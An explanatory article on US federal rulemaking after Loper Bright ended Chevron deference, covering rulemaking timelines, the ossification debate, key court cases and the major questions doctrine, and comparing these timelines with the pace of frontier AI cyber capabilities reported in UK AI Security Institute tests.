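# US agency rulemaking after Chevron and the speed of AI risks

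## How does a US agency make a rule, and how long does it take?

US federal agencies write much of the country's binding law, but only under powers that Congress has granted them by statute. From 1984 to 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered, a practice called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves how far an agency's power reaches. The change matters for artificial intelligence because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, gain new abilities within months. To respond, an agency needs a power that a court will recognise and a procedure fast enough to use it. The procedure was already slow when Chevron deference was in full force, so much of the delay has nothing to do with the 2024 decision.

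Congress passes laws, called statutes, and government bodies called agencies carry them out. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits air pollution, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets workplace safety standards. Delegation is when a statute gives an agency or the President power to make rules or orders. A rule binds everyone in a class, such as every employer who puts up scaffolding. An order binds only the parties it names, such as a company forbidden to ship a certain product. Agencies also issue guidance, which explains how they read the law or plan to use their discretion and doesn't bind anyone outside the agency.

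A valid agency rule has the same force as a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* takes that principle from a 1987 appeals court decision. The report says Congress delegates rulemaking power to agencies perhaps mainly for their technical expertise. Congress can take that power back by amending the statute, canceling a rule, or refusing to fund a rule's enforcement.

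### The steps of a rulemaking

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the standard procedures for making a rule and for challenging one in court. To make a rule through the standard process, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them and publishes the final rule. The agency does much of the work before it publishes the proposal.

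That labour is the gathering of evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, described how OSHA goes about it in GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). The impulse may come from a petition, an accident investigation, inspectors' findings or research. Staff then assess the risk, and study whether employers have the technology to comply and can afford it. Courts have held that OSHA must make this study industry by industry. Much of the information sits inside private workplaces, which OSHA's researchers can generally visit only if the employer agrees. A survey needs White House approval, and designing one and getting it approved takes at least a year. Where a standard would weigh heavily on small businesses, OSHA must also convene a panel of their representatives, which takes several more months. (An agency writing a rule on frontier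 models would start from a similar position, since a handful of companies hold most of the evidence.)

The draft then goes to the White House, where the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews "significant" rules under a 1993 executive order. According to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP), a rule is significant if it is likely to have an economic effect of at least $100 million, interfere with another agency's work, alter benefit or loan programs, or raise "novel legal or policy issues". Almost any binding rule on frontier AI would meet the novelty test. The agency must supply a cost-benefit analysis, and OIRA circulates the draft to other agencies and checks it against the President's preferences, though it can waive review. President Trump has added a "ten-for-one rule" for new regulations, which OIRA helps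 agencies carry out.

After review, the agency publishes its proposal and the legal authority for it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The public usually has 30 to 90 days to comment. The agency must respond to significant comments and may change the text in response, but courts strike down a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow. A significant rule goes back to OIRA before final publication. The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and the rule can take effect 30 days later at the earliest, with some exceptions.

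Opponents can then challenge the rule in court. For an OSHA standard, they have 60 days to do so. Under the APA, a court may throw out a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory power, violated the Constitution or skipped a required step. The APA also lets a court compel an action that an agency has unreasonably delayed. Congress can cancel a new rule by a fast-track resolution under the Congressional Review Act of 1996.

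The APA exempts some actions from notice and comment, including guidance and matters involving a military or foreign affairs function. The good cause exception also lets an agency skip notice and comment when they are impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments on it.

A 30-day comment period and the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect add up to only two months. Rulemaking takes years because of the work between those periods and the intervals when nobody works on the rule.

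### How long rules have taken

The GAO measured how long OSHA took to issue the 58 significant safety and health standards it finished between 1981 and 2010, counting from the first public sign that work had begun. The average was 93 months, or seven years and nine months. The fastest standard took 15 months, and the slowest, a rule on scaffolds in construction, took 19 years. On average, 39 of the 93 months came after the proposal, so more than half of the time had passed before the public saw a draft. The average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

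Experts and officials told GAO that OSHA's standards took so long for three main reasons, which were procedural requirements added since 1980, the strict standard by which courts review OSHA's rules, and shifting priorities. The third is a matter of management. When OSHA's leaders moved staff to one standard, work stopped on others that had been urgent a year earlier. GAO's Revae Moran told a Senate hearing in 2012 that in some cases her office could not tell why a standard had taken so long, as EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reported. Time frames set by Congress or a court seem to have helped. The nine of the 58 standards that had them took an average of 55 months, about half as long as the rest. But nine is a small sample, and for at least three of them Congress had also waived steps such as public comment.

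People died while OSHA worked on a rule to prevent combustible dust explosions. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee in 2012 that federal accident investigators had urged OSHA to write one nearly six years earlier. Two years after that warning, sugar dust exploded at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. Three years later, iron dust killed five more in Tennessee, and OSHA still had no rule.

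OSHA is an extreme case. EHS Today reported that it took 50 percent longer than EPA on average, and two to five times as long as other agencies. The samples are also old. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a more recent rule, in which EPA took three years to change one number, the national limit on fine particles in the air. EPA processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the APA requires only a "concise general statement". It published the rule in March 2024, while Chevron deference still applied.

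### The ossification debate

Many legal scholars blame procedure for these delays. They say rulemaking has "ossified", a term that dates from a 1990 conference at Duke Law School and that Thomas McGarity popularized in a 1992 article. In their view, courts, presidents and Congress have each added to agencies' duties since the 1970s, until agencies either take far too long to make rules or give up and issue guidance instead. They blame the courts most, because judges examine an agency's reasoning closely, in what lawyers call hard look review, and agencies write enormous explanations in advance to defend their rules.

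In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) tested the thesis at the Interior Department, which manages public lands and protects endangered species. They compared every notice-and-comment rule that the department proposed from 1950 through 1975 with every one it proposed from 1976 through 1990. If the thesis were right, the later period should have had fewer rules, more abandoned proposals, longer delays and more use of informal substitutes. Instead, the number of rules rose by more than half. The department finished 88 percent of its proposals in the later period, compared with 89 percent in the earlier one, and rough counts showed no large shift to informal substitutes.

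Most of Interior's proposals became final within a year, both before and after 1976. Before 1976, about 80 percent did so within 200 days and 90 percent within a year. Afterwards, only 40 percent did so within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and it took two years to reach 90 percent. Yackee and Yackee did not think this alarming. McGarity himself had described one to two years as normal for the Federal Trade Commission in the 1960s, and had complained of rules that took five years. Fewer than one percent of Interior's rules took that long. Yackee and Yackee's earlier paper, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), looked at rules from across the government between the 1980s and 2006 and also found no strong sign of ossification.

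Pierce (2012), one of the thesis's main defenders, replied to Yackee and Yackee in the same journal issue with *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. Pierce objected that they counted only the time after the proposal, and that they counted every rule, while the thesis concerns the hundred or so rules a year with high economic stakes, not routine ones. Pierce cited a study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues of 90 EPA rulemakings on toxic air pollutants. Those rulemakings took about four years on average before the proposal and a year and a half after it. If Interior's rules followed the same ratio, Pierce reasoned, the two years that Yackee and Yackee found would become six to eight.

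That last step is weak, because it applies a ratio from contested pollution rules to a department whose rules include those on hunting seasons and parks. Pierce also conceded that nobody had yet studied a large sample of high-stakes rules from start to finish. But the objection about the clock is sound, and GAO's figures for OSHA show the same pattern. A rule restricting frontier models would clearly be contested and expensive, so the EPA and OSHA averages are a better guide than Interior's.

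The cause of the delay is less certain than its length. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules in which Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong found almost no link between White House review and the time a rule took. Pierce's example of rulemaking without courts is a federal board that Congress set up in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. The only procedure it had to follow was to give reasons, and no judge could review its actions. The board still took years to do what was needed, though it finished within five, which is fast for a high-stakes problem.

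All of these samples end by 2011, so the delays in them arose either before Chevron or while courts still deferred to agencies under it. Rulemaking was slow even with that deference, and restoring it would not make rulemaking quick.

### A rule calendar beside AI progress

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that a model from the AI company Anthropic was the first to take over AISI's small, weakly defended network from start to finish. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

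AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models beat it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports success in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a configuration error gave them extra starting access, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do. The two networks also differ too much to calculate a growth rate. Still, the tests in mid-November answered the question AISI had left open in April.

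The table shows when a final rule would appear at each of the measured speeds if a US agency had begun work on it in the month of that first report.

| Measured speed | Months from start to final rule | Final rule if work began in April 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA's fastest standard, 1981–2010 | 15 | July 2027 | GAO |
| EPA's fine-particle limit, 2024 | 36 | April 2029 | Caputo |
| OSHA standards with time frames from Congress or a court, average | 55 | November 2030 | GAO |
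| EPA rules on toxic air pollutants, average | 66 | October 2031 | Pierce |
| All significant OSHA standards, average | 93 | January 2034 | GAO |

Even an agency with a finished proposal would probably have acted too late. At Interior's pace after 1975, a proposal published on April 7, the day Anthropic announced its model, would have had a 40 percent chance of becoming final by October 24, about three weeks before the hardened network was breached.

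The gap looks wider under estimates of the general trend. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. For software tasks, AISI cites a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length would have grown roughly ninefold, or just over three doublings, in the time OSHA took to issue its fastest standard. The argument does not depend on extending that trend over 93 months, which would be unwise. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favour government approval of new models before release, but they count the mismatch between agency timelines and AI progress among the largest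 obstacles to their proposal.

Some rules go out of date more slowly than AI models do. A requirement to test each new model before release would remain useful after a jump in ability more than a list of dangerous skills would, or a numerical limit based on one spring's tests.

### What speed costs

OSHA's fastest standard, which took 15 months, updated the limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances. A court threw out the entire standard. Years later, experts were still asking for a change in the law that would let OSHA revise a group of outdated health standards together, without analyzing each hazard separately. Taking longer does not guarantee that a rule will survive either. OSHA worked for more than eight years on an ergonomics rule, and Congress cancelled it soon after it came out. But if an agency neglects the evidence in its hurry, its rule is easier to overturn in court.

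Faster rulemaking also reduces public input. Yackee and Yackee quote a 1959 National Park Service rule that covered the public's views in one sentence, which said the agency had considered "all relevant matters presented", so readers cannot tell whether anyone had commented. In 1986 the same agency wrote nearly 6,000 words about the comments on its rule for signs and structures in Lafayette Park, across from the White House. The average Park Service final rule grew from 849 words before 1976 to 4,014 afterwards. Some of the added text is padding to protect against lawsuits, but some of it lets outsiders see the agency's reasons and object to them. Losing public input could be serious for AI rules, because the people best placed to spot a technical mistake mostly work outside government.

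Rules made in haste can also lock old technology into law. When Congress created OSHA, it told the agency to adopt existing industry standards within two years and let it do so without public comment. OSHA did, and hundreds of its requirements still rest on about 200 of those standards. GAO found that by 2012 the vast majority had not changed since their adoption, despite decades of advances in equipment and machinery. The APA's procedure applies to amending or repealing a rule as well as making one, so an agency that skips the procedure when it makes a rule must usually follow it to correct a mistake. A rule on AI models written in a hurry in April 2026 would have rested on tests of a weakly defended network, and the agency would now be starting a second rulemaking to account for what had changed by November.

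## What did Loper Bright change, and what did it leave in place?

*Loper Bright* changed how much weight judges give an agency's reading of an unclear statute when opponents of a rule argue that the agency had no power to make it. Agencies kept every power that Congress had clearly granted them, and judges still defer to them on facts and policy.

### Chevron's two steps

Chevron deference takes its name from a 1984 case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a plant could add a polluting machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Opponents of this approach thought each machine was a source, and the Act's wording allowed either reading.

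In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), Chief Justice John Roberts describes the two-step test that came out of *Chevron*. At step one, the judge used the ordinary tools of legal interpretation to see whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, Congress's answer controlled. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge moved to step two and had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was permissible, even if the judge thought another reading was better. In *Chevron*, the Court upheld EPA's bubble at step two.

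The justices later justified step two by presuming that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute that an agency runs, it means the agency to fill it. Agencies could also change their reading of a statute. In *Brand X*, a 2005 case about broadband, the Court let them do so even after a court had adopted a different reading, unless that court had found the statute unambiguous.

By 2024 Chevron deference was weaker than its reputation suggested. It mostly covered readings that an agency had adopted through notice-and-comment rulemaking or a formal hearing. It didn't apply to major questions, where judges demand clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court had not deferred under Chevron since 2016, but lower courts still did. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, counts more than 18,000 court decisions that cited Chevron over forty years.

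### The herring case

The case that ended Chevron deference was about fishing boats. A 1976 fisheries statute lets the government require boats to carry observers who collect data. Congress named three groups of boats that must pay for the observers, and the Atlantic herring fleet was not one of them. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service, part of the Commerce Department, issued a rule that could make herring boats hire observers at their own expense. The Service estimated that this would cost up to $710 a day and might cut owners' annual returns by as much as 20 percent. Several fishing companies sued. An appeals court in Washington found the statute not entirely clear and deferred to the Service. Another in Boston also upheld the rule, but didn't explain which of Chevron's two steps it had relied on.

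The Supreme Court took both cases only to decide the fate of Chevron, and it never ruled on who should pay the observers. On June 28, 2024, it overruled Chevron by six votes to three. (Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson sat out *Loper Bright* itself and voted only in the companion case, *Relentless v. Department of Commerce*.)

Roberts relied on section 706 of the APA, in which Congress told reviewing courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". The section requires courts to review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially, but it has no such requirement for questions of law, so Roberts concluded that judges must answer those themselves. He also rejected the assumption behind step two that a gap in a statute shows Congress chose the agency to fill it, because lawmakers often leave statutes unclear by accident. Judges routinely find the best meaning of unclear statutes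 in cases that involve no agency, and Roberts saw no reason for them to do otherwise when an agency is involved. A permissible reading is therefore wrong if another is better. He thought deference was least suitable when the unclear words set the limits of the agency's own power.

Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, pointed out that section 706 doesn't tell judges how closely to review an agency's reading. A judge who asks whether the reading is reasonable still decides a question of law. She also cited leading cases from the 1940s, just before Congress passed the APA, in which the Court deferred to agencies, including one that accepted the labor board's view that newsboys were employees. Roberts conceded in a footnote that the section doesn't explicitly require fresh review, but replied that some things go without saying. Kagan seems to have the stronger argument on the text alone, and the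 majority needed history to support its position.

The Court based Loper Bright on the APA, which is a statute, so Congress could presumably amend it to restore deference, either in general or for a single law on AI. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that Chevron deference violates the Constitution. If a majority adopted that view, Congress could not restore deference by statute.

### What judges still accept from agencies

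Judges may still learn from an agency's reading of a statute. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), the weight they give it depends on how thorough the agency was, how good its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. In the Supreme Court's *Relentless v Department of Commerce oral arguments* (2024), the fishing companies' lawyer, Roman Martinez, said that a judge who hears the agency out and remains unconvinced rules against it under *Skidmore*, but had to accept its reading under Chevron.

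In AI cases, courts will often give an agency's reading of a statute little Skidmore weight. Roberts wrote that a reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept it since. An agency applying a 1970s statute to a frontier model can't claim either. It can still rely on its technical knowledge, since Roberts also accepted that an agency's reading may be particularly informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

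On facts and policy, judges owe agencies more than Skidmore weight. The Supreme Court stressed this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A federal board had approved the line after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval because the board had not studied the effects of extra drilling and refining elsewhere. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that judges interpret a statute afresh but give substantial deference to the choices an agency makes within its powers, such as how far a study should reach. This deference would protect an AI regulator's finding that a model can breach a hardened network, or its decision to require ten test runs rather than five, but not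 its claim that it has the power to require tests at all.

The Supreme Court also left in place every decision that had upheld an agency action under Chevron, including the one about EPA's bubble. A court's deference to the agency is not enough reason to overturn one. Kagan doubted that this protection would last, and she noted that it doesn't cover agency interpretations that nobody had yet challenged in court.

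For a new technology, the most useful thing the Court left in place is the express grant of discretion. When the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave a choice to the agency, the judge must respect the agency's choice. Roberts cited a statute that exempts some companions for elderly and infirm people from wage law and lets the Labor Secretary define who they are, and another that lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define by regulation what counts as a "substantial safety hazard". He also cited statutes that let an agency fill in the details of a scheme, or act where it finds action "appropriate" or "reasonable". In all these cases, the judge independently decides where the grant ends and checks that the agency has reasoned properly within it.

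At oral argument, Kavanaugh had suggested to Martinez that Congress could plan for change by writing a word like "reasonable" into a statute, so that an agency could deal with conditions five or ten years later without going back to Congress. Martinez agreed and said that such words usually confer discretion.

Courts still enforce the limits of a grant of authority, though. The Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines that federal judges consult in sentencing, had said that some changes in sentencing law could count as "extraordinary and compelling reasons" for early release, even though Congress had not made those changes retroactive. The Supreme Court disagreed. *Lenity After Loper Bright*, a commentary from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion cited *Loper Bright* for the point that the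 Commission may give meaning to a statute only within boundaries that Congress sets and courts discern.

### One AI clause, written two ways

Suppose Congress had passed this clause in 2023: "No company may release a dangerous AI model without a license from the Secretary of Commerce." Congress did not define "dangerous". In 2026 a company wants to release a model that can break into well-defended corporate networks but would not help anyone build a weapon. The Secretary has issued a rule that treats such models as dangerous. The company argues that "dangerous" means likely to cause death or physical injury, as it does in most safety laws.

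Under Chevron deference the Secretary would probably have won. A judge who found the word ambiguous would have asked only whether a reasonable person could call that model dangerous. Today the judge has to pick the better reading. The Secretary's test results might persuade the judge, but if the company's reading seems even slightly better, the company wins. If the Supreme Court agreed with the company, every later Secretary would have to read the word as physical danger, whatever models could do by then, until Congress amended the clause.

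Now suppose that the drafters had added a few words after "dangerous AI model": "as the Secretary defines that term by regulation, considering its capacity to cause serious physical or economic harm". A judge reading the statute independently would now conclude that Congress gave the definition to the Secretary. A rule covering models able to break into corporate networks would fit comfortably within "serious economic harm", but a rule covering models with no capacity for serious harm would fall outside the Secretary's authority. The added words would make the rule safer in court, but no quicker to write. When models gain another ability, the Secretary can revise the definition, although that normally requires another notice-and-comment rulemaking.

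*Loper Bright* makes little difference to the clause with the added words, since judges would have respected the authority they grant in 2023 too. The decision matters when an agency has only the word "dangerous" to work with.

### Kagan's case for deference

Kagan thinks the majority expects too much foresight from Congress. At oral argument, she asked who should decide whether a new product is a dietary supplement or a drug. She said judges should use every legal tool they have, but sometimes the law gives no answer, because language has limits and so does "our ability to predict the future". When that happens, she would rather leave the answer to people who have seen a thousand such cases.

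Justice Kagan's dissent gives harder examples. One is when a string of amino acids counts as a protein, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Another is whether the gray squirrels of Washington State are distinct from other western gray squirrels, since the Fish and Wildlife Service protects "distinct" populations of animals. In her view, such questions call for scientific knowledge, experience of how a program works, or a choice between competing goals. She argued that agencies have the knowledge and experience, and that they answer to an elected President for the choice. She included the rules that will constrain AI development among the matters on which courts would now play "a commanding role".

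Roberts answered that courts handled technical statutes well enough before 1984. The parties, outside groups and the agency all explain the subject to the judge. If Congress wants the agency to have the last word, it can write that into the statute. When AI came up at the argument, Martinez similarly said that judges should leave policy alone and decide only what the law is. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected instead that Chevron deference let the law change with each administration, so nobody could rely on it.

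Jackson worried that an agency would have to act on its best guess about a vague term and then wait for someone to sue. Appeals courts in different parts of the country might disagree, and settling the question could take years. She also expected more lawsuits, because challengers have a better chance when judges don't defer to the agency. Martinez replied that everyone else has to work out what the law means and act on it, and that agencies would not be paralyzed.

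Roberts's answer works well for future statutes, because drafters know the rules and can add the dozen words needed to give an agency discretion. It is much weaker for existing statutes, which are all that an agency facing a new AI capability this year has to work with. Drafters wrote many of them while Chevron was in force, and Kagan could find only two in forty years that told courts not to defer. Still, deference would not have favored AI regulation in particular, because it would have helped an administration that wanted to exclude AI from a statute as much as one that wanted to include it.

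### How agencies have fared in court

Craig gathered the decisions that cited *Loper Bright* in its first six months, up to December 27, 2024. The set contains all 111 from the federal appeals courts, ten from the Supreme Court, 28 from state courts, and the 121 from federal district courts that seriously engaged with the case. It leaves out roughly 150 district court decisions that mostly mentioned the case in passing. The lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84 percent of the time, but upheld other agency actions, such as orders, more than 60 percent of the time.

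The 84 percent figure doesn't measure the effect of *Loper Bright*. Craig thinks courts would have overturned many of those rules anyway, though the decision made it easier. Companies and states also choose which rules to challenge, and often where to sue, so the rules that reach a judge within months are likely to be the most disputed ones. Agencies may have done better with other actions partly because a challenge to an order often depends on the facts of one case, and judges still defer to agencies on facts.

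Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) examined more than 1,500 agency interpretations of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 77 percent of the time when judges applied *Chevron*, 56 percent when they applied *Skidmore*, and 38.5 percent when they read the statute without deferring to the agency. But judges chose which test to apply, and some may have chosen *Chevron* when they already agreed with the agency. Losing *Chevron* will therefore probably lower agencies' win rates by less than those gaps suggest.

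### Broadband and gun kits

Two decisions from early 2025 show how differently an old statute can fare when judges apply it to newer technology.

One concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful traffic. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can impose strong net neutrality rules only if broadband is a "telecommunications service" under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, like a telephone line, rather than an "information service". The FCC classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002. It reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, changed it back in 2017, and returned it to telecommunications in 2024. Courts upheld the first three decisions, largely because of Chevron deference. Gorsuch recited much of this history at the *Relentless* argument as an example of what was wrong with Chevron.

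In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the FCC's 2024 choice without deferring to the agency. It held that broadband providers offer an information service and set the net neutrality rules aside. Companies now have a more stable law to plan around. But a future FCC can't restore the rules just by changing its interpretation, as it could before. It will need a different ruling from another court or a new statute from Congress.

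The other decision, the Supreme Court's March 2025 ruling in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, was about kits from which a buyer can build a gun at home with no serial number. Police sent about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives issued a rule that treated some kits as firearms, so that sellers would have to mark them and run background checks. Nobody sold such kits when Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, but the Act's definition of a firearm includes weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire a shot.

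The Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in an opinion by Gorsuch, perhaps the fiercest critic of Chevron on the bench. He relied on ordinary English, in which people call something they bought at IKEA a table even before they put it together. One kit in the case took a beginner about 21 minutes to turn into a working gun, and Gorsuch readily called it a weapon. The victory was limited because the challengers had attacked the whole rule before anyone enforced it, which meant the government only had to show that the statute covered some kits.

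The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. Congress defined a firearm largely by what an object can do or can easily be made to do, so the definition can cover new products. The 1996 Act sorts services into two categories that suited the industry of its day, and broadband has features of both. An agency applying an existing statute to AI should therefore have a better chance if the statute covers anything capable of a certain harm than if it lists kinds of equipment or service.

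### Legal risk that lasts for years

Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court gave challengers more time to sue. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 wanted to challenge a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit card fees. The general deadline for suing over a federal agency's action is six years. The justices held 6–3 that the six years start when the rule first injures the challenger, not when the agency issues it. If Commerce issued an AI rule in 2027, a company founded in 2040 could be the first to argue that the statute never allowed the rule. Many regulatory statutes set shorter deadlines that run from the date of the rule, such as the 60 days for OSHA standards. *Corner Post* did not change those deadlines, and Congress could include one in an AI statute.

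*Ohio v. EPA* (2024), decided the day before *Loper Bright*, shows how a rule can stall even when nobody disputes the agency's power to issue it. EPA had written a plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifts across state lines. The plan covered 23 states, but separate lawsuits removed 12 of them, at least temporarily. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to put the plan on hold for the companies and states that had sued. The majority thought EPA had probably failed to explain why the same limits made sense with fewer states taking part, although commenters had raised the point. Justice Barrett, writing for the dissenters, thought the objection had barely come up in the comments and that EPA's method didn't depend on the number of states.

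A rule on frontier models would be easy to challenge with the same argument. Any competent opponent will comment that models will change before the rule takes effect. The agency will have to explain in advance why its limits would still make sense, which will lengthen its explanation and delay the rule.

### The pending case on the Sentencing Commission

*Loper Bright* covers how judges read statutes. It doesn't settle how they should treat an agency's reading of its own rules, which can still receive a separate kind of deference. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) limited that deference to rules that remain genuinely ambiguous after a judge has tried every other way of interpreting them. This could matter a good deal for AI, because an agency with a valid rule on models "capable of serious cyberattacks" could issue guidance within weeks explaining that a newly discovered skill counts. How far a court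 would accept that explanation depends on *Kisor*.

The Supreme Court is now considering a doctrine similar to that deference in *Beaird v. United States*. The Sentencing Commission publishes commentary on its own guidelines, and in *Stinson v. United States* (1993) the Court told judges to follow the commentary unless it contradicts the guideline it explains. Appeals courts disagree about whether *Kisor* changed that, according to *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). On April 20, 2026, the Court agreed to decide whether *Stinson* still states the right rule. The Justice Department agreed with the defendant that it doesn't, so the Court appointed a private lawyer to defend *Stinson*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Taps Ex-Alito Clerk To Defend Sentencing Deference* (2026).

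The justices heard the case on October 13 and had not ruled by early December. They seemed sceptical of ending the deference, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*, and some wondered whether thousands of prisoners would ask for new sentences. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reported that Gorsuch feared a "pretty big hole" in the Court's rejection of deference, while the other justices appeared less troubled. The Commission is unusual because it sits within the judicial branch, so the justices could easily limit their opinion to it. A broader ruling would affect how far any agency can rely on guidance to keep an AI rule up to date.

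## When would an AI rule count as a major question?

Since *Loper Bright*, an agency defending its powers in court needs the best reading of its statute. Under the major questions doctrine, it also needs clear authorization from Congress if it claims a power of vast economic or political significance. An agency with only broad or vague statutory wording can therefore lose a case it would ordinarily have won. Courts would very probably use the doctrine to strike down a rule requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a frontier model, if the agency relied on an old, general statute. A narrow rule on reporting AI incidents would probably not trigger it.

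The justices disagree about where the doctrine comes from and how far it reaches. They argued about both in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs. Seven justices wrote opinions, which are a good guide to how they would treat an AI rule.

### From cigarettes to student loans

In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA could not regulate tobacco, even though the agency's authority over drugs seems to cover nicotine. Congress had defined drugs to include any non-food product intended to affect how the body works. But the FDA had repeatedly said that it had no power over tobacco, and the majority doubted that Congress would have given it authority over so large an industry in such cryptic language. Congress gave the FDA that power in a new statute in 2009.

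*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) was the first majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine." The Clean Air Act required EPA to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. Under President Obama, EPA decided that this system included generating less of the country's electricity from coal, which went well beyond making each plant run more cleanly. The Court held that the phrase was too vague to give EPA that power. EPA had rarely used the provision and had never claimed so much power under it, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass laws that would have done something similar.

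A year later, the Court decided *Biden v. Nebraska*. The Education Secretary may "waive or modify" the rules on federal student loans during a national emergency, and the Biden administration relied on that power when it tried to cancel about $430 billion of debt during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court held that the power did not authorize the cancellation. The majority rejected the government's argument that Congress passes emergency statutes precisely so that officials can deal with the unforeseen.

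In these cases, and in two others about a pandemic ban on evictions and a vaccine rule from OSHA, the justices looked at five things:

- how much money and political controversy the claimed power involves
- whether the agency has claimed the power before
- whether the statute is old, or its wording vague
- whether the subject lies outside the agency's expertise
- whether Congress has considered granting the power and refused

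Judges don't add these up like points. The FDA lost the tobacco case even though public health is its business.

They also disagree about whether the first factor can trigger the doctrine alone. Gorod, Frazelle and Rowell (2023) argue that economic and political weight is never enough. In their view, a challenger must also show that the agency is trying to change and expand its authority fundamentally. Justice Brett Kavanaugh treats weight as the usual trigger and uses the other factors to judge whether Congress spoke clearly enough. The two approaches often produce the same result. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court let the government require vaccination for millions of health care workers under a general power to set safety conditions for health facilities. The rule was plainly major and the statute did not mention vaccines, but the government had long required such workers to take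 precautions against infection.

### The tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The President may then "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, among many other actions. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits. He relied on those two quoted words, "regulate" and "importation", to put tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 percent on goods from nearly every other country. Small businesses and a group of states sued, and on February 20, 2026, they won in the Supreme Court by six votes to three.

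Chief Justice Roberts wrote for all six on the meaning of the statute. A tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. None of the other eight verbs in IEEPA, such as "block", "prohibit" and "investigate", lets the President raise money. The clause containing "regulate" also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional. The government's best historical evidence was a 1975 lower court decision that upheld President Nixon's tariffs under the same words in an older statute. Roberts replied that one cautious decision from a specialized court had not settled what the words meant.

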